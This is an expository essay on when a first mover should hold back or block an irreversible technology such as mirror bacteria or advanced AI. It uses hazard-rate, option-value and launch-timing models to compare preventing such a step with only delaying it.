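# Blocking a technology when others will later face the same choice: prevention, delay and trust in later decision-makers

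## The choice: go ahead, hold back or block

Some technologies eventually allow a single laboratory, company or government to take a step that nobody could undo, such as releasing an organism that spreads by itself or publishing the design of a weapon. The first party with that power is the first mover. The ordinary advice to a first mover is to take the step only if the good it would do is greater than the harm. That advice suits a one-time decision by a single party, but it fits badly when others will later get the same choice, because the first mover's refusal does not bind them. The step never happens if they all refuse too, but if one of them goes ahead, the first mover's refusal has changed only when the step is taken and who takes it.

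A first mover who sees this may try to stop everyone. That is a much larger undertaking than refusing privately, because it interferes with people who have done nothing yet, may fail, and rests on one party's judgment of what is good for all. Whether it is worth trying depends largely on the people who will decide later, and the first mover may know very little about them.

### Three acts

Going ahead means developing or releasing the technology. Holding back means declining to do so while leaving the choice open to others. Blocking means trying to take the option away from others as well, or to make it harder for them to go ahead, by imposing a rule, denying them materials or using force. A ban that some people can evade still counts as a block, though a weak one.

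*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) mentions a sports team that plans a surprise birthday party for its coach, while one player thinks it would be more fun to tell him beforehand. Suppose the party is on Saturday, and consider the first player to be alone with the coach that week. She can tell him, which no teammate can undo. She can keep quiet, but that decides only what she does, and every teammate may get a similar chance before Saturday. Or she can persuade the captain to fine anyone who talks. At first, keeping quiet and arranging the fine have the same result, because the coach knows nothing either way. The difference matters if a chattier player gives him a lift home on Thursday, since the fine might stop that player from telling him.

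The same difference appears in the case of mirror bacteria, where far more is at stake. Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things overwhelmingly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Nobody has made one. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologists Adamala and Glass recount that they began work on a mirror cell around 2018, partly in the hope of making drugs that the body would not break down. They changed their minds after learning that immune systems, and the viruses that infect bacteria, recognise their targets largely by molecular handedness and might not detect a mirror bacterium at all. Other leading researchers did the same, including, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, recipients of a three-million-dollar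 US grant awarded in 2019 to build mirror cells.

If these scientists had only closed their own projects, they would have held back, and any other laboratory could have picked up the work. Instead, in December 2024, they joined more than 30 researchers in asking that nobody create such organisms. A public appeal binds no one, so it is at most the beginning of a block. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, followed by government measures to ensure that mirror bacteria cannot be created. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes a precedent for this order, in which scientists paused their own work with viruses and US government rules followed later.

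Government measures have now begun. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved in July, prohibits federal funding for the research it classes as most dangerous, and a summary by Clemson University says the definition explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. This block is partial. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy covers only federally supported work and leaves privately funded research to a working group. The law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes the policy's statement that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research by all US entities.

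A laboratory that holds back gives up its own results, whereas a block takes results away from others, some of whom may have had no interest in the dangerous step. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the July policy for this reason, telling CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat illness. Adamala and Glass would stop only work on large mirror molecules, such as genomes, that could lead to a living cell, and would leave research on small ones free.

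A first mover can hold back and also try to block others. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, recommends that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and work with China and other scientific powers on restraint backed by monitoring and verification. The study argues for an unconditional commitment because the organism would be dangerous whoever made it, so making one would not protect the United States from one made elsewhere.

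### Irreversibility: one permission is enough

A step is irreversible when restoring the earlier situation is impossible or would take more money or effort than anyone would spend. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia, to remind him of home and to hunt. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced them before Austin did, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, but those people's restraint made no difference once he had acted.

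The step can also be a disclosure. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it. None of the four governments had changed its mind, but it took only one other party with the option to disclose the mechanism to end the secrecy.

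Irreversibility comes in degrees. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when one party can act for all, even mistakes that others can undo are a problem, because undoing them costs money and the harm may occur before anyone notices. But people can still choose differently after a reversible mistake, which they can't do after an irreversible one. The central asymmetry is therefore that the technology goes ahead if any one party agrees to it on any occasion, while abstaining requires everyone to refuse every time.

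Conservationists have long known that wild land has to be defended repeatedly. In *Leave Wilderness Alone*, Kenneth Brower recalls what his father David, the first executive director of the Sierra Club, used to tell his children about the industries that wanted to mine and log it, "They only have to win once. We have to win every time." In the fifty years after the US Wilderness Act became law in 1964, its opponents campaigned against it repeatedly, and one bill that the younger Brower describes would have removed protection from nearly 60 million acres.

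Yet the Act was still in force after those fifty years, with about 110 million acres under it. High Country News reports the elder Brower's view that no environmental victory is permanent, though it also calls wilderness designation the most permanent one available. The asymmetry makes a refusal hard to maintain, but defeat isn't certain. The Act may have lasted because a developer who might once have needed only a permit now needs Congress to change the law. A good block raises the number of people who have to say yes. At the extreme this reverses the asymmetry, as in the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The drawback is that one overcautious member can then stop something good.

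### Prevention and delay

A block prevents a step if nobody ever takes it, and delays the step if somebody takes it later than they otherwise would have. The outcome can differ from what the first mover intended; for example, someone who hopes to prevent the step may only delay it.

The party is an easy case because the option to spoil the coach's surprise expires on Saturday, so five days of silence are enough to prevent it. Most technologies have no such deadline. A mirror bacterium would be as dangerous in 2060 as in 2040, unless people had found a defence in the meantime. So if nobody has taken the step by a given date, an observer can't tell whether it has been prevented or only delayed.

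*The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, reviews about 40 large-scale bans from the last thousand years and concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements". But its chart of how long the bans lasted includes only those that had ended, so every ban in it was bound to be a delay, whatever happened to the others. Kelly's longest-lasting examples, including guns in Japan and ocean-going ships in Ming China, also concern technologies that already existed. A country that gives up a known technology is in a different position from a world in which nobody has invented it yet.

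In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which discusses advanced AI, Matthijs Maas uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay as a weaker measure. Maas notes that many people who fear advanced AI want only to delay it, because they think the world should eventually have it in a safe form. The biologists Adamala and Glass take a position between the two on mirror life. They would stop the research unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is acceptable.

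### Who decides later

"Others" covers three sorts of people, and a first mover would have to find out about each in a different way.

Present rivals already exist, so one can count their laboratories, read their papers and trace their money. The scientists who warned about mirror life do not believe that anyone is now actively pursuing mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. That is evidence about intention, and the evidence about capability is less reassuring. BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 conclusion of the UN's scientific advisory board that continued progress could cut the cost of creating mirror life and widen the range of actors able to try. It is possible to judge one of these correctly and the other badly. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell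 nobody. He guessed correctly that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war came he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and so set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

Successors in the same office, such as the next president or the next head of the laboratory, inherit the first mover's powers. The useful evidence about them is how hard the rule is to repeal and how earlier rules have fared. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) says on its page for the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the July 2026 policy replaced a US policy of 2024. That change tightened the rules, but a later administration could loosen them by the same route, without a vote in Congress. This is one reason to expect a policy of this kind to be less permanent than a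 statute like the Wilderness Act.

A first mover can observe almost nothing about later generations. Two signatories of the mirror-life warning, writing in Think Global Health, estimate that the capability is 10 to 30 years away. Some of the people who could use it in 30 years are small children now and have no plans to uncover. A first mover can only reason from trends in cost, how long similar taboos have held, and the likelihood that these people will know more than anyone does today. The fact that they will probably know more is a reason to leave them the choice, and a strong one if the step would take it from them.

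### Expected value and hazard

Expected value helps in comparing these choices. It is the average of an act's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a step has a 90 percent chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of doing harm worth 200. Its expected value is 9 minus 20, or −11, so it is a bad bet even though it will probably turn out well.

Holding back scores zero only if nobody else acts. If somebody else is certain to take the same step with the same odds, holding back also scores −11, and the first mover gains only time.

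How long a block delays the step depends on the hazard, which is the chance that someone takes the step in a given period if nobody has taken it yet. With a steady hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance that nobody takes the step is 95 percent over one year and about 60 percent over ten. Real hazards change, and the UN board's remark about falling costs is a reason to expect this one to rise. In the long run, a block prevents the step, rather than just delaying it, only if the hazard shrinks fast enough.

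### What the answer depends on

The choice between the three acts depends on four quantities, one of which is how long the block lasts. A block can delay a technology without covering everyone, but it has to cover whoever would otherwise have developed it first. A funding ban that misses the best-financed private laboratory may cause no delay.

The choice also depends on what the time gained is worth. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, argues that the years before mirror life can be created are valuable because governments can develop safeguards alongside the science. Kalra and colleagues expect less from defences, which they treat as a limited fallback, and would use the time for legislation and treaties because these are slow to arrange. Either benefit has to be weighed against the delay in whatever good the technology would have done.

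It also matters who acts next, and how carefully. A common objection to holding back, which Maas reports on Verfassungsblog, is that it leaves the technology to less scrupulous developers. This is sometimes true. Kalra and colleagues expect mirror life to be pursued by those who reject the warnings, those who believe they can control the risk and those who want a weapon, and none of these groups seems likely to be more careful than the biologists who stopped. In other cases the next party is slower and better prepared, and then a block does some good even if that party eventually takes the step.

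The last consideration is how reliable the first mover's own judgment is. Adamala and Glass worked towards a mirror cell before deciding that nobody should make one, and their later view may be the mistaken one. The technical report behind the warning is about 300 pages long, and Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times. A first mover inclined to go ahead has a particular reason for doubt if others with the same option have declined it. When any of several well-meaning parties can act alone, the most optimistic one is the one that acts, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. They find a similar pattern where any one party can stop a project, except that the most pessimistic party prevails.

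## When a block prevents and when it only delays

A block prevents a step only if the hazard shrinks fast enough afterwards, and a small model shows how fast that is. The model was made for this report, but its arithmetic is the kind actuaries use for human lifetimes.

### A chain of refusals

Divide the future into periods, which can be years, terms of office or whatever suits the case, and suppose that the first mover refuses in period 0. Write q(t) for the hazard in period t. The chance that everyone refuses in period 1 is 1 − q(1). For restraint to last through period 2, everyone must refuse in period 1 and again in period 2, which has a chance of (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)). Continuing in this way, the chance that nobody has taken the step by the end of period T is

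S(T) = (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(T)).

The hazard combines the chances that each party with the choice will go ahead. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1 percent chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The hazard can therefore be near 10 percent even if no laboratory is reckless. It also rises as more people acquire the means. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines an extreme case in which do-it-yourself tools let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions.

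Suppose first that the hazard is constant. Then S(T) = (1 − q)^T, which shrinks towards zero for any q above zero. Someone eventually takes the step, after 1/q periods on average, which is ten periods at a hazard of 10 percent and a hundred at 1 percent. After 50 periods, people would still be refraining in 0.5 percent of worlds with the higher hazard and 60.5 percent of worlds with the lower one. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who lives during those 50 periods. But after 500 periods the second figure has fallen to 0.7 percent, so the lower hazard delays the step, on average tenfold, but almost never prevents it in the long run.

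In *Nuclear War*, Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer best known for his work in cryptography, compares the risk of nuclear war to playing Russian roulette once a day. With 600 chambers in the gun instead of six, the player can expect to live a hundred times as long and has only about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month, but death is still certain if the game goes on. Hellman thinks every small war and every false alarm is another pull of the trigger, so halving the world's nuclear arsenals would not make nuclear war any less inevitable. He thinks even abolishing the weapons would not, because people would still know how to build them and would be under great pressure to do so in a war.

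Predictions of this kind have a poor record. The novelist and scientist C.P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) objects that the comparison with coins assumes independent tosses, whereas people react to what has just happened. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. This is a good objection to assuming a constant hazard, but the formula for S(T) still holds, because each q(t) is already the chance of the step given that nobody has taken it so far. A fright that makes people careful lowers q in the next period. What matters, then, is whether and how fast the hazard falls.

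### How fast the hazard has to fall

Suppose the hazard is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, so that q(t) = 1/(t+1). This looks encouraging, since the hazard is down to 1 percent by period 99 and to a tenth of that by period 999. But the chances of refusal are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and when one multiplies them, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. What remains is S(T) = 1/(T+1), which goes to zero. Someone is still certain to take the step. (The average wait is nevertheless infinite, because a few worlds hold out for so long. In half of them the restraint fails in the very first period, so an average can be a poor guide to how long a block will last.)

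If the hazard falls faster, with q(t) = 1/(t+1)², it starts at 1/4, then drops to 1/9 and 1/16. Terms cancel much as before, giving S(T) = (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which is 3/4 after one period and approaches 1/2 as T grows. In half of these worlds nobody ever takes the step, although somebody could have taken it in any period.

| Hazard in period t | Nobody has acted after 10 periods | After 50 | After 500 | Ever |
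|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 34.9% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1) | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1)² | 54.5% | 51.0% | 50.1% | 50% |

In general, there is a positive chance that the step never happens if no single hazard is 100 percent and the sum q(1) + q(2) + q(3) + … stays below some fixed number. If the sum grows without limit, the step is certain to happen eventually. This is because 1 − q is very close to e raised to the power −q when q is small, and multiplying such numbers adds their exponents, so S(T) approaches zero only if the sum of the hazards is infinite. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, the next four terms add more than another half, the next eight do too, and so on. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.65.

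Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the same condition for catastrophes that would end civilisation. They treat time as continuous, so the sum becomes the area under the hazard curve, and survival is possible only if that area is finite.

The table also shows why a long record of restraint is weak evidence that a block has prevented the step rather than delayed it. Until about period 68, restraint is more likely to have survived under the constant 1 percent hazard than under the hazard that falls with the square, even though the step is eventually certain under the first and has an even chance of never being taken under the second.

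If the hazard falls fast enough, the total risk can stay low even though the hazard never reaches zero. Some people conclude from the constant case that only zero is good enough. According to The Strategist, advocates of nuclear abolition argue that even halving the risk of war every year would never bring it to zero. This is true of the risk in any one year, but a 1 percent risk that halves every year adds up to only 2 percent over all time. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, did a similar sum for a 1 percent annual risk that falls by a fifth each year and got a total of 5 percent.

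In *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes at length, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the condition in which such sums stay small existential security. He describes it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", an existential risk being one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A steady risk of 1 percent a century would not qualify, since humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent to 0.81 percent, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Ord recommends a strict budget of risk for the whole future, which each generation would use sparingly.

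*What is existential security* points out one exception. If the future has an end, a constant hazard can be low enough that the event probably never happens. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years, by which time the last stars may have died. The same holds for shorter horizons, such as the few days before the coach's party.

### What one refusal can change

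If the later hazard is a constant q per period, a first mover who would otherwise have gone ahead gains an average wait of 1/q periods by refusing. The length of that wait depends entirely on other people. If the first mover then gets a second turn and makes that whole period safe, the average wait grows by exactly one period, whatever the hazard is. A five-period moratorium adds five periods if the hazard then returns to its earlier level. Neither can turn delay into prevention, because the hazards still sum to infinity after a few of them are removed.

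Preventing the step requires something that lowers the hazard at later turns too, most obviously an institution. But an institution that halved a constant hazard forever would double the wait and still only delay the step. The hazard has to keep falling, which seems to require each generation to work harder than the last. Ord thinks this extra effort may not be necessary, because knowledge and institutions carry over from one century to the next and people may at some point run out of dangerous new things to invent.

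The number of people with the choice may also be growing. If it doubles every period, each person's willingness to go ahead must halve every period to keep the hazard constant, and fall faster to reduce it. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1+t)². The total risk is finite if technology grows as the square root of 1+t, but infinite if it grows as (1+t)^1.5. The safety effort is the same in both cases, so whether it prevents the catastrophe depends on how fast technology grows.

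### Thorstad's bound

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses similar arithmetic to calculate the value of reducing a recurring risk once. The event in his chain is human extinction rather than a decision. In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

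Thorstad proves that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving all later risks unchanged, gains fv. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of a single century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. If people are certain to survive the century, their expected future, including that century, is worth v/r. Removing the risk raises their chance of getting that future by r, so the gain is r times v/r, which is v. A higher risk makes it more likely that people need saving, but it also shortens the future they can expect if they are saved.

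Longer efforts achieve more, but the gain is still limited. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth at most N centuries. Cutting the risk by 90 percent in every century forever, starting from 20 percent per century, is worth 45 centuries. The chain of refusals also gives a gain of 45 periods, since reducing a constant hazard from 20 percent to 2 percent per period lengthens the average wait from 5 periods to 50.

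A century of human life is worth a great deal, and Thorstad argues only against the claim that reducing such risks has astronomical value. The bound also assumes that later centuries are worth no more than this one. If their value grows in proportion to time, the most one can gain by making this century safe is v/r, and if it grows with the square of time, the limit is roughly 2v/r². In the second case, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20 percent, and nearly 50,000 if it is 0.2 percent. So the bound is lowest for people who think the risk is highest. For the same reason, a first mover who believes that later decision-makers are very likely to go ahead should expect little from a single refusal.

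In the companion paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects to the common practice of measuring reductions in total risk over all time, which hides this problem. Reducing that total by even one part in 100 million is more demanding than it sounds. For humanity to have that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, while many who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People alive now can affect the risk in nearby centuries but have much less influence on distant ones. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk is a problem of coordination between generations. A first mover who wants a refusal to last has much the same problem.

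### If the danger later passes

The best reply to Thorstad, which he sets out himself, is that the risk may be high now and fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". If it is short, surviving it leads to a long, safe future whose value is no longer limited to a few centuries. If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century for ever after, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because people will probably not survive to the end of it anyway. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety, while the second might as well enjoy the time.

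A temporary block can prevent a step if the hazard, the chance in each period that someone takes the step if nobody has yet, will fall for reasons unrelated to the block. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent for 20 periods and zero after that. With no block, there is a 12 percent chance that nobody ever takes the step. A complete ban for the first ten periods raises this chance to 35 percent, and a ban for all 20 raises it to 100 percent.

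Thorstad doubts there is reason to expect this fall in risk. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how wisdom would reduce the risk so much and so soon. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, which were never the main worry, but would do little in the near future against an engineered disease.

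Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for the hazard to fall. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. In a poor society people have urgent uses for money, so the planner accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. Richer people gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard rises and then falls, and its total over time is finite. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft for making consumption the source of the danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. In the 2024 version the hazard depends directly on technology, which they believe answers the criticism. Thorstad also objected that real societies may not choose the best policy, since each country would rather let others pay for global safety.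 That objection still applies here, because a first mover usually faces many governments and laboratories, and no single planner decides for them all.

Forecasts give some support to the idea that the annual risk will fall. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term predictions) and subject experts estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity. The experts' median was 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. These figures imply an annual risk of roughly 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05 percent between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' medians imply hardly any fall, from about 0.06 to 0.05 percent a year. These annual rates are rough because they are calculated from the medians of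 separate questions. Neither group made forecasts beyond 2100, and whether the total risk is finite depends on how the annual risk changes after that.

The effect of a block also depends on what ends the dangerous period. If the danger passes because people develop defences, a block that also stops work on those defences will postpone safety for as long as the block lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the extreme case, in which all technology stops where it is. Today's hazard would then continue for ever, and a catastrophe would be certain. Returning the world to its condition in 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that standing still is perfectly safe only if no risky technology already exists.

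This is an argument against stopping everything, and it applies much less to a block on one technology. The 2024 version says that discouraging tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may do more good than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that attempts to keep technology secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade". Clancy answers that a delay of several years could be worthwhile if other technologies are advancing quickly. In one of his scenarios, a delay in the science behind new bioweapons lasts until advances in artificial intelligence have produced a defence. Somebody might still make the weapon after that, but the defence would prevent mass deaths.

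### When the block is the mistake

The discussion so far assumes that going ahead would be a mistake. If the first mover instead wrongly blocks a technology that would have done far more good than harm, the same chain of later decisions helps, because one permissive decision-maker is enough to correct the error. At a constant hazard of 10 percent, the correction takes ten periods on average, and the good the technology would have done in the meantime is lost. Later decision-makers can't correct a mistaken decision to go ahead in this way, which is a reason to refuse when in doubt.

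The advantage disappears if the block is entrenched. A rule strong enough to give the hazards a finite sum may prevent a good technology as well as a bad one. With a hazard of 1/(t+1)², half of all mistaken blocks would never be corrected.

A temporary block on asteroid deflection could be right even if a permanent one would be wrong. According to *High risk, low reward*, Ord and others think that research on deflecting asteroids is a bad idea at present, because people with military or commercial aims would be more likely to send one towards the Earth than away from it. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century. Even if asteroids accounted for all of that risk, a ban lasting three centuries would expose humanity to a risk of only about three in 10,000. A permanent ban would leave the hazard in place forever, and a constant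 hazard, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain if people are around for long enough.

An ideal block would keep stopping harmful technologies but eventually allow beneficial ones. In the model, the yearly chances of permission would need a finite sum if the step is harmful and an infinite one if it isn't. The scientists who want to stop work on mirror life ask for something like this when they leave room for compelling evidence that the danger is acceptable. Such a block can work only if later decision-makers can tell the two cases apart and the rule still lets them act on what they find.

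## What a delay is worth

A block that only delays a step can still be worthwhile, because people can use the time to find out whether the step is dangerous, make it safer, or prepare for its effects. Meanwhile, they go without any good the step would have done and stay exposed to any dangers it would have removed.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. They showed that planners who simply compare the average benefit of building with its average cost will build too readily when better information is on its way. A planner who leaves the land alone can still build next year, but can't bring the wild land back after building. Leaving it alone therefore has an additional value, called option value, which comes from keeping the choice open until more is known.

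Suppose a step is equally likely to bring a benefit worth 10 or do harm worth 8. Its expected value is 1, so a first mover who has to decide today should go ahead. Now suppose she can wait a year, which would reduce the benefit to 9. If she learns nothing in that year, the expected value of going ahead falls to 0.5. If she learns which outcome the step would bring, she goes ahead only in the good case, so the expected value of waiting is half of 9, or 4.5. The information adds 4 and the delay subtracts 0.5, so she does better by 3.5 than if she had acted at once. With these numbers, waiting a year is better than acting today if her chance of learning the outcome is above one in eight.

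The argument depends on irreversibility. If she could undo the step cheaply, she could go ahead today and stop when bad news came.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered a planner whose choice nobody else could take away. A first mover's choice stays open only while everyone else holds back too. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that somebody else takes the step at once, with the same odds. Holding back is then worth 60 percent of 4.5 plus 40 percent of 1, or 3.1. A block that kept everyone from acting for the year would restore the value to 4.5. So part of the option value is available only to a first mover who can block, and that part grows with the chance that somebody else will act.

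### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People learn some things about a technology only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the benefit or harm. The firm learns both by scaling up, which risks locking in a dangerous technology, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. The two kinds of learning can interact, since some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough.

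The firm in this model knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows or how skewed its incentives are. She can impose an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the scale of the technology in each period. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap. The regulator raises the cap when the news is good enough and otherwise leaves it where it is.

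To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast she would scale up if she ran the technology herself with only the information she has. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy, including any tax, does better in the worst case over what the firm knows and how skewed its incentives are. No policy can guarantee a better result than her own plan, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. The cap guarantees at least that result because the firm can't exceed it, and would go slower only if it had learned something worrying or expected to learn something useful. If that reason is strong enough to slow down a firm that likes risk, it is also strong enough for society.

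Other policies can match this guarantee, but the regulator might later want to abandon them. For example, the firm could change its pace just to influence the next rule, or the regulator might learn that the case she designed the policy for can no longer arise. The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides the guarantee and never leaves her wanting to switch to one that is at least as good in every case and better in some. This is useful to a first mover who can't bind her successors, because they would have reason to keep such a rule, provided they want what she wanted.

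The model also covers technologies that are either on or off. For these, the speed limit becomes an earliest starting date, which changes as new information arrives. Mirror bacteria may be close to this case, since a single living cell could multiply by itself and there may be no small, safe version to learn from. Advanced AI is more gradual. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looked premature, because later systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But people know this only because there was no pause, and going ahead could have turned out badly.

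The model has one firm, and the regulator can stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. Those two questions are most of the problem for a first mover with foreign rivals.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Some scientists have proposed a moratorium on sending radio messages to extraterrestrials until people know whether contact would be dangerous. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, objects that people would never find out. He defines the value of sending a message as the chance that somebody detects it, multiplied by how good or bad the response would be, minus the cost. Nobody knows whether the response would be good or bad, and he thinks only detecting extraterrestrials could settle it. If so, a moratorium meant to last until people know more would last until the search for signals succeeds, which may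 never happen.

Haqq-Misra's formal proof that his question about extraterrestrials is unanswerable doesn't work. It relies on Alan Turing's result that no single method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Haqq-Misra shows that such a method would also reveal whether his question has an answer. He would need to show the reverse, that an answer to his question would solve Turing's problem.

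The informal argument is better. If nobody can learn anything relevant by waiting, the moratorium has no option value, and defending it requires assuming that contact would probably be harmful. People who assume the opposite should start sending messages when they can afford to. Haqq-Misra also describes a neutral policy, under which people keep listening and sending until either succeeds, then stop sending while the world discusses what to do.

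Information can be worth waiting for even if it doesn't settle the question, as long as it could change the decision. Defenders of messaging extraterrestrials say that city lights and a century of stray radio signals have probably revealed Earth's presence already. Scientists can study how far away such signals are detectable, and the answer would affect how much danger a deliberate message adds. Haqq-Misra himself expects messaging to become much cheaper as telescopes identify better targets, which is a reason to wait unrelated to danger.

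### Waiting for a safer version

Waiting can also make the step itself safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a simple model by Binder (2021) in which a single dangerous step would end other dangers if it succeeded. Waiting makes the step safer but leaves people exposed to the other dangers for longer.

Suppose that launching an advanced AI today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers this risk at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. Until the launch there is also a background risk of 1 percent a year that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, kills everyone. A successful launch removes the background risk. The chance that humanity survives if the launch takes place after t years is

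e^(−0.01t) × (1 − 0.2 × e^(−0.1t)),

where the first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance of surviving the launch.

| Years of delay | Survives the wait | Risk at launch | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 18.1% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| 7.9 | 92.4% | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 15 | 86.1% | 4.5% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 81.9% | 2.7% | 79.7% |

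The best time to launch is after about 7.9 years, when another year of research would reduce the launch risk by about 0.9 percentage points and another year of waiting would add about as much background risk. Two thirds of the gain from waiting comes in the first three years. After 20 years the launch is much safer than it was at the start, but the background risk from the wait is greater than the reduction in launch risk.

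In this model, people should launch once the launch risk has fallen to the annual background risk divided by the sum of that risk and the annual rate of safety progress. Here that is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. If the background risk were 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, they should wait for the launch risk to fall to about 1 percent, which would take 30 years. Nobody knows the background risk to within a factor of ten, so the model can't be used to set a launch date, but it is useful for showing what the date depends on.

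So far the first mover has controlled the timing. Now suppose that she waits and a rival launches in year three, when her own risk would have been 14.8 percent. If the rival's risk is above 17.6 percent, about 1.19 times hers, humanity's chance of survival is below 80 percent and she would have done better to launch at the start. This can happen even if the rival is safer in year three than she is today, because waiting also exposes everyone to three years of background risk.

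If the rival's risk is twice hers, survival falls to 68.3 percent. If she is unsure whether this rival will launch at all, planning to wait the full 7.9 years is worse than launching today once the chance of the rival's launch is above about 26 percent. If she knew the rival's launch date, she could launch just before it and get 82.7 percent, though the rival might also try to launch first. Stopping the rival until year 7.9 would raise survival from 68.3 to 84.0 percent, a gain of nearly 16 points, while she can gain at most 4 points by waiting.

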